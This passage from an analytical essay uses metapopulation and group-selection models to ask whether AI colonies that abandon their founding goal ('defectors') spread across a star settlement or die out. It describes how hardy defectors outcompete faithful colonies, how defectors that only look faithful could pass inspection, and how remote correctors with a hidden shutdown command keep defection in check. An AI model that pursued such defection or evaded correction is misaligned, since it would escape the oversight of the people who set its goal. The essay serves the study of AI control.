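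The direction can reverse if there is no outside source. In Slatkin's second model, all migrants come from within the set of populations, and new types keep appearing. Death and refounding make these populations more alike, because when a colony refounds its neighbour, two different colonies become two similar ones. An illustrative settlement has 1,000 colonies of 100 copies each, a migration rate of 0.001 and one new type per million copies made. By Slatkin's measure, it contains the equivalent of 2.2 equally common types if colonies never die, but 1.6 if one colony in a thousand dies each generation and is refounded from a propagule pool. The type that the colonies come to share is the one whose colonies happened to survive, whether or not it is faithful to the founding goal.

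A ship from the nearest star fits the propagule pool much better than the migrant pool, because its cargo comes from one colony. If that colony makes all its copies from one master file, *k* would be 1 even for a ship carrying ten thousand identical copies. The new colony would then start either entirely faithful or entirely defecting.

Founding a colony with a mix of AIs from different colonies would take deliberate effort. The shipbuilders would have to collect files from many colonies, load them and let the copies run side by side at the destination. Radio makes the files easy to collect, but a file from 100 light years away is at least a century old when it arrives. A colony that refuses on principle to run foreign software would have to make an exception for its ships.

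### A favoured defector's chance of spreading

Maruyama's result, that dividing a population leaves a type's chance of fixation unchanged, assumes that colonies never die out. In *The probability of fixation of a favoured allele in a subdivided population*, Barton (1993) calculated the chance of fixation when they do. His model has infinitely many populations. In each generation, a fraction *m* of the individuals move through a common pool of migrants, and a fraction λ of the populations die. Founders arrive immediately and fill each empty place within one generation.

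Barton expresses the rates of selection, migration and death relative to population size. His populations hold 2*N* genes, so he defines *S* = 4*Ns*, *M* = 4*Nm* and Λ = 4*N*λ. For a colony of *N* copies, these become

S = 2Ns, M = 2Nm and Λ = 2Nλ.

*S* measures the strength of selection against that of drift, and *M* is twice the number of immigrants per generation. If all founders of a new colony are identical, and migration and death are both rare, a single favoured defector takes over the whole settlement with probability

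2s / (1 + (Λ/MS)(1 − e^(−S))).

For *S* = 2, *M* = 0.02 and Λ = 0.1, the denominator is about 3.16, so a new defector's chance of taking over the settlement is about 0.63*s* instead of 2*s*. These values describe, for example, colonies of 100 copies in which defectors have a 1 percent advantage. Each colony takes in one immigrant every 100 generations and lasts 2,000 generations on average. In this example, colony death cuts that chance from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 158.

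The loss occurs when defection has to spread from one colony to the others. The defector takes over its home colony with probability 0.023, as before. Migrants from a defecting colony would then convert faithful colonies at a rate of about 2.31 per 10,000 generations, while faithful migrants would convert a defecting colony back at a rate of 0.31. Without colony death, the defecting colony's line has about an 86 percent chance of spreading.

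Colony death adds five losses per 10,000 generations, and refounding adds five gains, because a defecting colony gets its fair share of the vacancies. The totals are now 7.31 gains and 5.31 losses. By Barton's argument, the chance of spreading is one minus the ratio of losses to gains, or 27 percent. The defectors still gain two more colonies than they lose, but the added random gains and losses make the line much more likely to die out early.

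Mixed founders weaken this effect. A defector among the founders of a new colony is usually the only one and has to compete with the others. Its 1 percent advantage helps, so in the example defectors win about 2.3 times their proportional share of the vacancies. The table compares the two kinds of founding for the same colonies of 100 copies, using Barton's low-rate formulas.

| Average lifetime of a colony | Chance of taking over the settlement, identical founders | Chance, mixed founders |
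|---|---|---|
| No deaths | 1 in 50 | 1 in 50 |
| 10,000 generations | 1 in 72 | 1 in 60 |
| 2,000 generations | 1 in 158 | 1 in 70 |
| 1,000 generations | 1 in 266 | 1 in 73 |

With mixed founders, the probability never falls below *s*, which is half its value without deaths, but with identical founders it approaches zero when deaths are much more common than migration.

For colonies much larger than 1/*s*, Barton's formula implies that colony death halves a new defector's chance of taking over the settlement when a colony lasts, on average, as long as its migrants take to convert one other colony. For example, if colonies of a million copies each receive one immigrant every 1,000 generations and *s* = 0.01, about one defecting immigrant in 50 takes over the colony it enters, so a defecting colony converts a faithful one every 50,000 generations. If colonies also last 50,000 generations,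 a new defector's chance of taking over the settlement falls from 2 percent to 1 percent. If they last a million generations, it falls to 1.9 percent.

If colonies die much more often than this, a defector's chance becomes proportional to the square of its advantage. A defector with a tenth of the advantage then has a hundredth of the chance, so colony death protects much better against slightly favoured defectors than against strongly favoured ones.

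In the extreme case where all colonies are closed, meaning that none runs foreign copies, defection can spread only by refounding, which here favours neither side. In a settlement of 1,000 closed colonies, a defecting colony has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming the ancestor of all the others, whatever the defectors' advantage inside a colony. When this happens, it takes about 1,000 colony lifetimes on average, or ten million years if a colony lasts 10,000 years.

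The low-rate formula understates the effect when migration and death are more common. Barton solved the equations numerically for *S* = 1, with identical founders and deaths ten times as frequent as migration. In the low-rate limit, a favoured type's chance was 14 percent of its usual value. It fell to 8 percent at Λ = 1 and about 1 percent at Λ = 10. The last case could describe colonies that hold 5,000 copies and last 1,000 generations, with one immigrant every two generations and *s* = 0.0001.

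Barton's approximations agree well with exact solutions unless the populations are very small, but his model has no geography. He notes that Michalakis and Olivieri simulated populations on a plane and found a stronger effect than his formulas predict. Star systems are also spread out in space, so his figures may understate how much colony death weakens selection between them.

### Weaker selection in both directions

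Extra drift also helps types that selection would otherwise remove. A common measure of drift is *effective population size*, the size of a simple, well-mixed population in which chance would be as strong as in the real one.

*Selection in a Subdivided Population With Local Extinction and Recolonization* shows that when colonies die and are refounded, a type behaves as it would in a single population with a different size and selection coefficient. Its chance of fixation depends on the product of this effective size and effective selection coefficient. Death and refounding bring the product closer to zero, so favoured types become less likely to take over and disfavoured types more likely. The paper's simulations support its predictions for both the probability of fixation and the time it takes.

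Cherry (2004), in *Selection, subdivision and extinction and recolonization*, likewise found that the chance effects of colony death and refounding can make selection less important, including when new populations have several founders. Whitlock (2003), in *Fixation probability and time in subdivided populations*, points out that earlier work often assumed that new types are beneficial. That assumption would leave out defectors that local checks keep at a slight disadvantage, which are the ones that matter most in a well-guarded settlement.

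Barton's formula for weak selection gives a way to estimate the effect on them. With identical founders, a favoured type's chance in his model is

2s / ((1 + Nλ)(1 + λ/m)).

For the colonies of 100 copies that last 2,000 generations, the denominator is 1.05 × 6, or 6.3. A settlement of 1,000 such colonies has 100,000 copies, but selection in it is about as effective as in a single population of 16,000. The table shows the results of Kimura's formula for both sizes, with the defector starting as one copy in 100,000 in each case.

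| Selection coefficient of the defector | Chance of taking over, no colony deaths | Chance of taking over, colonies last 2,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 30,000 |
| 0 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| −0.0001 | about 4 × 10^(−13) | 1 in 720,000 |

Colony deaths cut a favoured defector's chance of taking over by a factor of six and raise a disadvantaged defector's chance by a factor of more than three million. If a million defectors of each kind arise over the settlement's history, the favoured kind would almost certainly take over with or without colony deaths, though deaths would delay it. The disadvantaged kind would almost certainly never take over without colony deaths, but with them the expected number of takeovers is about 1.4. On these numbers, turnover delays takeover in a badly guarded settlement but can remove most of a well-guarded settlement's protection.

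This applies only to slight disadvantages. If local checks held defectors at a 1 percent disadvantage, their chance of taking over the whole settlement would still be effectively zero. Local checks therefore need to be stricter in a settlement that expects its colonies to die often than in one whose colonies last.

The figure of 16,000 describes the strength of selection. For neutral types, which selection doesn't affect, Barton's formula gives the same settlement an effective size of about 850,000, more than eight times the number of copies it contains. The number is so large because nearly isolated colonies can preserve different neutral types for a long time. Someone who put 850,000 into Kimura's formula and kept *s* the same would conclude that selection was unusually strong. Barton warns that the effect of population structure on a favoured type can't in general be worked out from its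 effect on neutral ones.

A disaster can weaken selection without destroying a colony. Aguilée, Claessen and Lambert (2009), in *Allele fixation in a dynamic metapopulation*, simulated populations of 50 to 1,000 individuals that repeatedly lost members at random and then grew back, and others that repeatedly split in two and merged. In all cases, the repeated small samples made a favoured type less likely to reach fixation, but faster to do so when it did. Splitting could also have the opposite effect on speed, greatly delaying fixation, because a type that was losing in one half could survive in the other. A colony might split this way if two of its planets lost contact for a few thousand years.

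When a colony of 1,000 copies loses all but ten, the loss adds about as much drift as 100 ordinary generations. The colony avoids this drift if it then makes every new copy from an undamaged archive, because the survivors are no longer its only ancestors.

### Whether colonies die at all

These effects require colonies to die fairly often, but well-prepared AI colonies might hardly ever die. Forethought's proposal to keep backups at many sites, described earlier, would work within a single star system. A colony could place working computers and factories on several planets, moons and asteroids, so that those surviving a local disaster could rebuild the rest.

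Suppose that a colony has five sites, that a natural disaster destroys each site once in 10,000 years, and that rebuilding a site takes ten years. If the disasters are independent, the colony loses all five sites at once about once in two quadrillion years. As with stored bits, the main danger is a cause that strikes every site together. The colony's star will eventually die, but a star like the Sun lasts billions of years, and the colony could foresee its death.

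Chance deaths hardly matter when colonies live that long. The large colonies described earlier convert a neighbour every 50,000 generations. If a generation lasts a year and a colony survives for a billion years, death reduces a new defector's chance of taking over the settlement by about 0.005 percent.

Some models of interstellar settlement assume much shorter lifetimes. In *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect*, Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues (2019) asked whether the Galaxy could be full of settlers even though none seem to have come to Earth. In their steady-state simulations, each settlement can send a probe up to 10 light years at 1 percent of light speed, but only some star systems are suitable. The stars move at about 30 kilometres a second, so a settlement with no suitable target in range can wait for one to drift closer.

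They write *X* for the fraction of suitable systems that hold a settlement, *T*ₛ for a settlement's average lifetime and *T*ₗ for the average time between its opportunities to send a probe. The fraction then changes at the rate

dX/dt = X(1 − X)/Tₗ − X/Tₛ,

which is Levins's equation with a founding rate of 1/*T*ₗ and a death rate of 1/*T*ₛ. In the steady state,

X = 1 − Tₗ/Tₛ,

provided that settlements last longer than *T*ₗ. Otherwise they die out. At equilibrium, each one founds an average of one new settlement in its lifetime.

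In one example from Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, about 4 percent of star systems are suitable, and *T*ₗ is 210,000 years. If settlements lasted a million years, 79 percent of the suitable systems would be occupied at any time. They simulated the case where settlements last only 125,000 years, and the formula predicts that none survive in that case.

Some populations survived in clusters where suitable stars happened to lie unusually close together. When one settlement in a cluster died, a neighbour could resettle its system before dying too. In other runs, settlements around two stars that moved together kept refounding each other for far longer than either settlement's lifetime. A typical cluster can have about ten systems when the average settlement has two suitable neighbours within range.

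Drift would be very strong in such a cluster. Ten colonies that keep refounding one another would all descend from one of them after about ten colony lifetimes on average, or 1.25 million years. If one of the ten had defected and the colonies ran no foreign software, it would have a 1 in 10 chance of being that ancestor. If it were, the whole cluster would be defecting, with no faithful neighbour in range to refound any of its colonies. A galaxy of many small clusters could therefore contain some wholly faithful clusters and some wholly defecting ones, even if defectors had no advantage.

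Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues chose a range of colony lifetimes and calculated what would follow from each, so their simulations don't show that colonies have short lives. They also count a settlement as dead when it can no longer launch probes, whether because it has gone extinct, exhausted its resources, or permanently changed to a culture that doesn't settle nearby stars. An AI colony that stopped launching ships would be dead in their model, but it could still have a billion copies running and the means to keep newcomers out. Nobody would be refounding it, so it would add none of the drift that Barton calculated.

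Expansion doesn't by itself imply that a society will be short-lived. According to Nautilus, Carl Sagan and William Newman argued that fast-growing societies might be short-lived and long-lived ones slow to expand. Jason Wright, who co-authored the 2019 model, replied that this confuses the growth of a whole species with the survival of individual settlements. He said that even if the pattern were true of one species, it would not be an "iron-clad law of xenosociology".

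If natural disasters rarely kill a well-prepared colony, most deaths would come from war, deliberate destruction or faults in software that every colony shares. Each of these would probably kill faithful and defecting colonies at different rates.

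## When colony death removes defectors and when it spreads them

Colony death removes defectors if defecting colonies die sooner than faithful ones, because faithful neighbours then resettle most of the empty systems. If defecting colonies last longer, the same cycle of death and resettlement spreads them. Which outcome occurs depends largely on what defectors do with the resources they no longer spend on the founding goal.

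In a hypothetical colony, copies build telescopes and repair a shared power station. Some defectors skip the repairs and use the time to copy themselves. These *draining defectors* become a larger share of the colony, but the station fails more often and the colony is more likely to die. Other defectors keep up the repairs but stop building telescopes and put the material into shelters and spare factories. These *hardy defectors* make their colony safer than a faithful one, because telescopes do little to keep a colony alive.

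Colony death can remove only the draining defectors. It favours whatever keeps colonies alive and launching ships, so if the founding goal uses any of a colony's resources, hardy defectors can put those resources into survival instead. The makers could shrink this advantage by telling faithful copies to secure the colony before they build telescopes. But a colony can always be made a little safer, so copies that took the instruction literally might never build the telescopes.

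A star colony might look healthy even with many draining defectors, until its first serious disaster. Technology Networks' *Cheaters Lessen Colony Survival Under Stress in Yeast Experiment* describes a similar pattern in MIT work on yeast that lives by breaking down sucrose. A yeast colony could survive with a high proportion of "cheaters" that don't help break down the sucrose, but it withstood a sudden shock less well than a colony of pure cooperators.

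### What group selection requires

Biologists have argued since the 1960s about whether the death of whole groups can preserve behaviour that leaves an individual with fewer offspring. The zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards proposed in 1962 that animals hold down their numbers to avoid exhausting their food. Restrained groups would outlast greedy ones, but a greedy animal in a restrained group would leave more offspring than its neighbours. *Beyond formal equivalence* (Martins and Nomura, 2026) describes the general puzzle that help which reduces the helper's own reproduction is widespread in nature, although selection among individuals should apparently eliminate it. Biologists call the helper an altruist, and its counterpart in an AI colony is the faithful copy that repairs the power station while the draining defectors copy themselves.

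John Maynard Smith's *Group Selection and Kin Selection* (1964) answered Wynne-Edwards with a model of mice in haystacks. One fertilised female founds a colony in each haystack, and her descendants breed there for several generations with no mice joining from outside. Wherever timid and aggressive mice share a haystack, the aggressive ones replace all the timid ones. All the mice then leave, mate at random and found new colonies. The haystacks with only timid mice produce the most mice to found them.

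In a haploid version, which is only an illustration, the outcome depends heavily on the number of founders. Suppose that *k* copies from a migrant pool found each colony, that one defector among them is enough to take it over, and that an all-faithful colony sends out *g* times as many copies as a defecting one. With a single founder, the faithful share of the pool grows whenever *g* is above 1. With two founders, it grows only if *g* is above 2 and the share is already above 1/(*g* − 1), which is 25 percent when *g* is 5. With ten founders, it shrinks from any starting level unless *g* is above 10.

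*Group Selection and the Evolution of Altruism* (Cooper and Wallace, 2001) concludes more generally that altruism can flourish only if groups stay isolated for several generations or altruists tend to group with altruists. A colony that runs no foreign software meets the first condition, and a ship that carries copies of one master file fully meets the second.

In the haystack model, all populations empty at the same time. In Levins's 1970 model, they die at different times, and those with more altruists die less often. Selection between populations acts only as fast as populations die and are replaced. For altruism to persist, deaths have to be frequent compared with the pace at which selfish types spread inside a population, and founding groups have to be small enough to keep the populations different. If a draining defector takes over in 2,760 generations and colonies live for a million,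 colony death comes much too late to protect the faithful copies in that colony, but it can still reduce the number of colonies the defecting one founds.

Scott Boorman and Paul Levitt's 1973 model had a large, permanent population with small, short-lived ones around its edge, and only the small ones could go extinct. Altruists could become common in the small populations if extinction was severe and much more likely where altruists were few, and if migration didn't erase the differences between populations first. Extinction gave altruists no advantage in the large population, because it never died out. A founding system with good backups would be like that large population, and the death of colonies elsewhere would not remove defectors from it.

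Bruce Levin and William Kilmer simulated the process in 1974. Altruists usually needed groups of at most a few dozen individuals, preferably closer to ten. Migration had to stay below about 5 percent per generation, and groups without altruists had to die often. Egbert Leigh gave stricter conditions in 1983. Selection between groups could generally override selection within them only if groups exchanged fewer than one successful migrant per group lifetime and each group drew its founders from a single parent group.

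Star colonies could stay within Leigh's limit on migration. In the earlier example, colonies of a million copies each take in one immigrant every 1,000 generations, and a defecting colony converts a faithful one about every 50,000 generations. If colonies live for 10,000 generations, that is 0.2 successful migrants per lifetime. If they live for a million generations, it is 20, and group selection would probably fail.

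The simulations limit group size because chance has to produce some groups made up almost entirely of altruists, and it rarely does so when groups are large. That limit is less of an obstacle for a colony that grows from one master file, because it starts with only one type however large it becomes. Slatkin and Wade observed in 1978 that all earlier models of group selection drew founders from a migrant pool, so those models understate how much colonies would differ if each ship came from one colony.

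Altruism can also survive in larger groups than the early models suggested. *Altruism can proliferate through group/kin selection despite high random gene flow* (2012) studies groups that repeat a shared task and adjust their behaviour according to how the last round went. Even without selection, the number of close relatives an individual has in a large group varies far more than a bell curve would imply, so rare altruists are sometimes concentrated in one group. AI colonies also seem likely to repeat tasks and adjust to feedback.

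The conditions look demanding among animals. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* lists rare migration, small groups, close relatives within each group, and the death of whole groups with no survivors joining new ones. It reports that most biologists consider this combination improbable. AI colonies could be designed to meet nearly all of these conditions, but that would protect only behaviour that helps the colony, such as repairing the power station, and not work on telescopes.

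A group can also suppress defectors from within. Leigh (1977), in *How does selection reconcile individual advantage with the good of the group?*, considers a gene that spreads by cheating when the body makes eggs and sperm, although it raises the population's death rate. Selection within the population can favour other genes that resist the cheat. Similarly, copies that refused to share power with draining defectors could suppress them without the colony having to die. They would have less reason to act against hardy defectors, which don't use more than their share.

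### How large the benefit has to be

Traulsen and Nowak (2006), in *Evolution of cooperation by multilevel selection*, condensed the requirement into a short inequality. In their model, members reproduce within groups, and a group that reaches its maximum size sometimes splits in two. When it does, a randomly chosen group dies to make room. A cooperator pays a cost *c* and gives a benefit *b*, which the rest of its group shares. Defectors in the game theorist's sense pay nothing, so they multiply faster inside a group, but groups with more cooperators grow and split sooner. If selection is weak and splits are rare, selection favours cooperators when

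b/c > 1 + n/m.

Here *n* is the maximum group size and *m* is the number of groups. Elsewhere *m* is the migration rate and *c* is either a founding rate or the speed of light, but those meanings don't apply to this formula.

For 1,000 groups of at most 100 members, the benefit of helping has to exceed 1.1 times the cost. For 1,000 groups of a million members, it has to exceed 1,001 times the cost, but for a million groups of that size, it only has to exceed twice the cost. Group selection can therefore sustain less valuable kinds of help in a settlement with more colonies.

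Migration raises the required ratio. If a new member moves to another group with probability λ, and a full group splits with probability *q*, migration adds λ/*q* to the right-hand side. Lehmann, Keller and colleagues (2007), in *Group selection and kin selection*, found that this extra term becomes twice the number of immigrants per generation when groups renew all their members every generation. Ten immigrants per generation would raise the required ratio by 20. They expect the same condition to hold when groups die out and others refound them, as long as every group competes equally with every other.

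In this model, a faithful copy that repairs the power station is a cooperator, but one that builds telescopes isn't, because the work reduces its own copying without benefiting the colony. The benefit *b* is then zero, and no number of colonies is enough to protect that behavior. A hardy defector that builds shelters is also a cooperator if doing so reduces its own copying, so the mechanism that protects repairs protects it too.

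Lehmann and colleagues object to calling any of this group selection, because they think a second name for the process only causes confusion. They derived the same inequality from *kin selection*, the theory that helping can spread because it benefits relatives who are likely to carry the same genes. In Traulsen and Nowak's model, migration and splitting are so rare that all the members of a group come to share one ancestor, so a cooperator helps its own kin. Wilson and Wilson's *Rethinking the Theoretical Foundation of Sociobiology* defends group selection and attributes part of the field's disarray to a reluctance to revisit its rejection in the 1960s. The choice of name matters little for AI colonies, because the copies in one colony are close kin and the inequality is the same under either description.

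A more serious problem is that existing models of group selection let all groups compete equally with all others, as *The cancellation effect at the group level* points out, while colonies would mostly compete for nearby vacancies. A healthy faithful colony might be surrounded by its own descendants, so the extra ships it launched would mainly take places from other faithful colonies. Lehmann and colleagues describe the same problem among individuals, where competition between relatives for local resources can cancel part or all of the benefit from helping. An inequality that assumes galaxy-wide competition therefore probably overestimates how well colony death would purge defectors from a settlement where ships travel only ten light years.

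### Beetles, viruses and bacteria

Michael Wade tested group selection on flour beetles in experiments published in 1976 and 1977. Each line had 48 groups, and each group began with 16 adults. After 37 days, Wade counted the beetles and used some groups to found the next 48. He chose the largest groups in one line and the smallest in another. After nine rounds of selection, groups averaged 178 beetles in the first line and 20 in the second, according to *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*.

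Wade didn't choose between the comparison groups, and their average size fell from more than 200 adults to about 50 over the same nine rounds. Flour beetles eat one another's young, which can benefit the cannibal while shrinking the group. Choosing the largest groups prevented most of this decline, although selection continued inside every group.

Wade's beetle experiment most closely resembles deliberate correction of AI colonies, because someone inspected the groups and chose which would have descendants. It shows that such a policy can hold back a harmful type even if nobody removes individuals within groups. But Wade could count beetles directly, whereas correctors would have to judge a colony's goal from light years away. If they refounded systems only from colonies that looked faithful, they would also select for defectors that looked faithful.

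In 2006 Benjamin Kerr and colleagues studied groups that die and refill without anybody choosing between them. They used 192 small wells to grow *Escherichia coli* bacteria and a virus that kills them. Every 12 hours a robot moved the contents to fresh medium and carried a little material between wells. In some runs material moved only between neighbouring wells, and in others it could move between any two wells.

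Two kinds of virus evolved. "Rapacious" viruses displaced "prudent" ones when both were in a well, but prudent viruses produced more offspring when they had the well to themselves. Prudent viruses came to dominate under local migration, and rapacious ones under unrestricted migration. A rapacious virus soon exhausts the hosts in neighbouring wells, so it keeps finding new ones only if it can reach distant wells.

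The rapacious viruses resemble draining defectors, so the experiment suggests that slow, short-range travel between stars could help contain such defectors. It also partly addresses the worry about local competition, because the benefits of keeping prudent viruses together outweighed the costs in this system. But colonies that exchange software by radio would have something much closer to unrestricted migration. The experiment also had no counterpart to hardy defectors. Prudent viruses won because restraint made them more productive, and a founding goal may not make a colony more productive.

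Chuang, Rivoire and Leibler (2009), in *Simpson's Paradox in a Synthetic Microbial System*, measured the conflict between levels of selection more precisely. They built two strains of *E. coli*. Producers made a molecule that switches on resistance to an antibiotic. Non-producers were almost identical but didn't use resources to make the molecule. Because it passes through cell membranes, they still benefited whenever producers were nearby.

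Producers can lose share in every group and still gain overall, an example of Simpson's paradox. Chuang and colleagues illustrate this with three groups of equal size in which producers start at 75, 50 and 25 percent. Each group loses five percentage points of producers, but the groups grow by factors of 4.5, 3 and 1.5. Because groups with more producers grow more, the producers' overall share rises from 50 to 53.3 percent.

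Price's equation, in a fuller form than the one used earlier, separates the two effects. If *w* is a group's growth, *p* its initial share of producers and angle brackets mark an average over groups, then

⟨w⟩Δp = cov(w, p) + ⟨wΔpᵢ⟩.

Here Δ*p* is the change in the overall share and Δ*p*ᵢ is the change within group *i*. In the example, the covariance between growth and the share of producers contributes 0.25, and the losses inside groups contribute −0.15. Dividing the total of 0.10 by the average growth of 3 gives the overall rise of 3.3 percentage points.

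Chuang and colleagues grew mixtures with 12 different proportions of producers in the antibiotic for 12 to 13 hours. Non-producers grew faster within every mixture, but cultures that started with a larger share of producers tended to end up larger, with a correlation of 0.988 across 21 trials. In 19 of the trials, the researchers pooled ten mixed cultures and found that the overall share of producers had risen by an average of 10.5 percentage points.

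They then used random sampling to create the differences between groups. They diluted a mixture with 10 percent producers so heavily that each of 288 wells received an average of two or three founding cells. After growth and selection, they pooled the wells and repeated the process. After five rounds, producers made up more than 95 percent of the total.

The small number of founders was essential, because larger founding groups were too similar to each other. When the cultures grew until they ran out of room, those that began with 20 percent producers reached about the same size as those that began with 80 percent, and the producers' overall gain disappeared. An old star colony that has used up its local material may be in the same position. Faster early growth would then no longer help faithful copies, and they could gain between colonies only if their colonies survived longer or launched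 more ships.

The experiment by Chuang and colleagues clearly shows that producers can lose share inside every colony and still gain share across the whole settlement. It can't show that group competition protects an arbitrary goal, because the researchers designed the producers to benefit the group.

### A settlement with two kinds of colony

For colonies that are already all faithful or all defecting, Levins's equation needs only a second type. The following model is an illustration with invented rates. Let *p*_F be the fraction of habitable systems that hold a faithful colony, *p*_D the fraction that hold a defecting one and *V* the fraction that are vacant. With time in thousands of years, suppose that

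dp_F/dt = 2p_F V − 0.2p_F − 0.001p_F

dp_D/dt = 3p_D V − 0.4p_D + 0.001p_F.

Given free room, a faithful colony founds two others per thousand years and lasts 5,000 years on average. A draining colony founds three per thousand years but lasts only 2,500 years. Each year, a faithful colony has about a one-in-a-million chance of becoming a defecting one.

The faithful colonies spread until only about 10 percent of the available systems are vacant. Most of a draining colony's ships then reach systems that are already occupied, so it founds only 0.3 colonies per thousand years. Its death rate is 0.4 per thousand years, so its line shrinks. Newly turned colonies keep replacing those that die, so defectors persist at about 0.9 percent of systems, while faithful colonies hold about 89 percent. Each colony that turns leads to an average of about four defecting colonies, including itself, before its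 line dies out.

The winner depends on each kind's ratio of death rate to founding rate, *e*/*c*. If colonies don't change type, each kind can replace its losses only when the fraction of systems that are vacant is at least its *e*/*c*. The kind with the lower ratio therefore fills systems until too few are vacant for the other to persist.

| Kind of colony | Founds per 1,000 years | Dies per 1,000 years | e/c | Result against faithful colonies |
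|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 2 | 0.2 | 0.100 | – |
| Draining | 3 | 0.4 | 0.133 | Stays rare |
| Draining, with many more ships | 5 | 0.4 | 0.080 | Takes over |
| Hardy | 2 | 0.1 | 0.050 | Takes over |

The third kind takes over because it founds colonies two and a half times as fast as faithful colonies do, even though its colonies die twice as fast. A high rate of colony death is therefore poor evidence that a settlement is losing its defectors.

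Purging also works only if colonies seldom turn. With the rates in the equations, defectors hold 0.9 percent of systems if a faithful colony turns once in a million years, 9 percent if it turns once in 100,000 years, and 31 percent if it turns once in 33,000 years. If colonies turn more often than about once in 15,000 years, the faithful ones die out because they can't replace their losses, even though draining colonies still die twice as fast.

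Hardy colonies can overtake faithful ones even if they arise only occasionally. Suppose the settlement has a million habitable systems and one turned colony in a thousand is hardy. A hardy colony then arises about every 1,100 years, and about half of these lines survive. The ratio of hardy to faithful colonies grows by about 10 percent per thousand years, so a surviving line becomes as numerous as the faithful colonies in roughly 130,000 years. During that time, colony death would keep removing draining defectors, so it might look as if selection were preserving the founding goal.

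### Capture and deliberate destruction

Draining colonies could also spread by capturing faithful ones, with ships or with software that their neighbours run. If a defecting colony surrounded entirely by faithful ones captures them at rate β per thousand years, capture moves β*p*_F*p*_D from the faithful fraction to the defecting fraction every thousand years.

While defectors are rare, each defector colony produces 0.3 new ones per thousand years by filling vacancies and about 0.9β by capturing other colonies. The total exceeds the death rate of 0.4 once β is above about 0.11, or one capture per 9,000 years. The steady supply of newly turned colonies lowers this threshold slightly, to about 0.097, because as defectors accumulate, they capture more colonies and leave more vacancies.

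Near that tipping point, when β is between about 0.08 and 0.095, a mostly faithful settlement keeps defectors in the minority, but a settlement that defectors already dominate stays that way. A temporary war that raised β could therefore leave defectors permanently dominant.

Faithful colonies might also capture defecting ones. Only the difference between the two capture rates matters in the equations, so β can stand for that difference. Which side wins would depend on technology and on how much a colony spends on weapons. *Steady-State and Dynamical Behavior of a PDE Model of Multilevel Selection* studies groups that compete in pairs and finds that the whole population can end up defecting when selection among individuals outweighs competition between groups. Faithful colonies therefore preserve the founding goal by fighting only if they win often enough to offset their losses to defection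 from within.

Suppose correctors destroy defecting colonies and leave the empty systems for others to resettle. While defectors are rare, faithful ships resettle almost all of these systems (more than 98 percent with the shares above). Once half of all colonies are defecting, faithful ships resettle only 40 percent, because draining colonies launch more ships.

If β is 0.3, a defecting colony captures a faithful one about every 3,700 years when defectors are rare. The number of defecting colonies then grows at a rate of about 0.171 per thousand years. To stop this growth, correctors must raise the defectors' death rate by at least that much, which means destroying each defecting colony within about 5,800 years on average. If detection and decision take no time, that allows a round trip at light speed to a colony 2,900 light years away. Because faithful colonies also keep turning into defectors,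 the average time allowed falls to about 5,300 years.

That range requires a command that destroys the colony on arrival, such as the hidden shutdown command considered earlier. If the correctors wait for a report and then send a ship at a tenth of light speed, they can reach only colonies within about 530 light years in 5,800 years.

The average of 5,800 years is also generous because the equations assume that destruction is equally likely at any moment, so some defecting colonies die almost at once, before they can spread. If every defecting colony instead survived for the same fixed period before destruction, unless it died of other causes first, that period could be no longer than about 3,000 years. The limits would then be 1,500 light years for a command and about 270 for a ship.

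Delay also makes defectors harder to remove. Once they dominate the settlement, the few remaining faithful colonies can recover only if correctors destroy defecting ones within about 3,900 years on average, so a policy that would have prevented the takeover may be too slow to reverse it.

Destroying colonies could work against hardy defectors, which ordinary colony death helps to spread. With the rates in the table and no capture, correctors would have to destroy hardy colonies within about 9,900 years on average. This longer limit may still be hard to meet, because these colonies have spent their resources on being hard to destroy.

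Correctors can undo the policy by destroying faithful colonies by mistake, because each loss leaves a vacancy and draining colonies have more ships ready to fill it. Even with no capture, draining defectors that escaped detection would take over if correctors mistakenly destroyed faithful colonies at an average rate above about once per colony every 15,000 years. A test that flags ten innocent colonies for every guilty one, as in the earlier example, is therefore dangerous for the settlement as well as for the innocent colonies.

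Replacing the defecting copies and leaving the colony's factories intact would return the system to the founding goal at once. Destroying the colony would leave the system vacant, and its goal would then depend on whichever ship arrived next. Replacement is preferable wherever the defectors can't resist it. Destruction makes most sense against a colony that refuses correction and is capturing its neighbours, if the correctors have good evidence and the power to succeed.

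Like Levins's original, the model leaves out distance. Defectors could fill one region while distant systems remained faithful, and an average across the Galaxy would hide this. The equations also assume that a faithful colony turns to defection instantly, leaving out the long period in which both types share a system. If there are only a few colonies, all the faithful ones could be lost by chance even when the equations predict that they persist. The model also treats every vacant system as habitable, although defectors that drain a system might leave too little for anyone to resettle it.

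The largest omission may be that goals and strategies keep changing. Draining colonies compete with one another as well as with faithful ones, and those that do less damage last longer. So over many colony lifetimes, a settlement that seemed safe from crude draining defectors could produce hardier ones.

The faithful colonies' advantage also depends on nearly every system being occupied. When almost every system is vacant, a faithful colony's line grows at about 1.8 per thousand years and a draining colony's at about 2.6, because founding new colonies quickly then matters much more than surviving for long. These conditions always exist at the edge of an expanding settlement.

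## Selection at the edge of an expanding settlement

In a settled region, any neighbour can resettle a system that falls vacant. At the edge of an expanding settlement, the vacant systems all lie on one side, and only the outermost colonies can reach them soon. Colonies founded there then found the next ones, so all the colonies farther out descend from the few that were at the front.

At the edge of an expanding settlement, small differences in colonies' habits can greatly affect how much territory they settle. Suppose ships fly 10 light years at half the speed of light, which takes 20 years. Faithful colonies spend 100 years building telescopes and ships before they launch, so their front advances 10 light years every 120 years. Defectors skip the telescopes and launch after 50 years, so their front advances 10 light years every 70 years. By the time the faithful front has advanced 1,000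 light years, the defector front has advanced about 1,700.

### The race for empty stars

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, worked out what such a race would select for. He assumed that colonists' values vary or can change, and that each colony is free to act on its own values. In his model, nobody can enforce a claim to an empty system, so the first ship to land gets it. He also assumed that technology has stopped improving and that the expansion has gone on long enough for the fastest lineages to take the lead.

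Suppose a colony stays in its system for *s* years and then launches *N* ships at speed *v*. Only one ship in *A* survives the flight of *x* light years. Leaving out the time a ship needs to stop, the next colony begins

T = s + x/v

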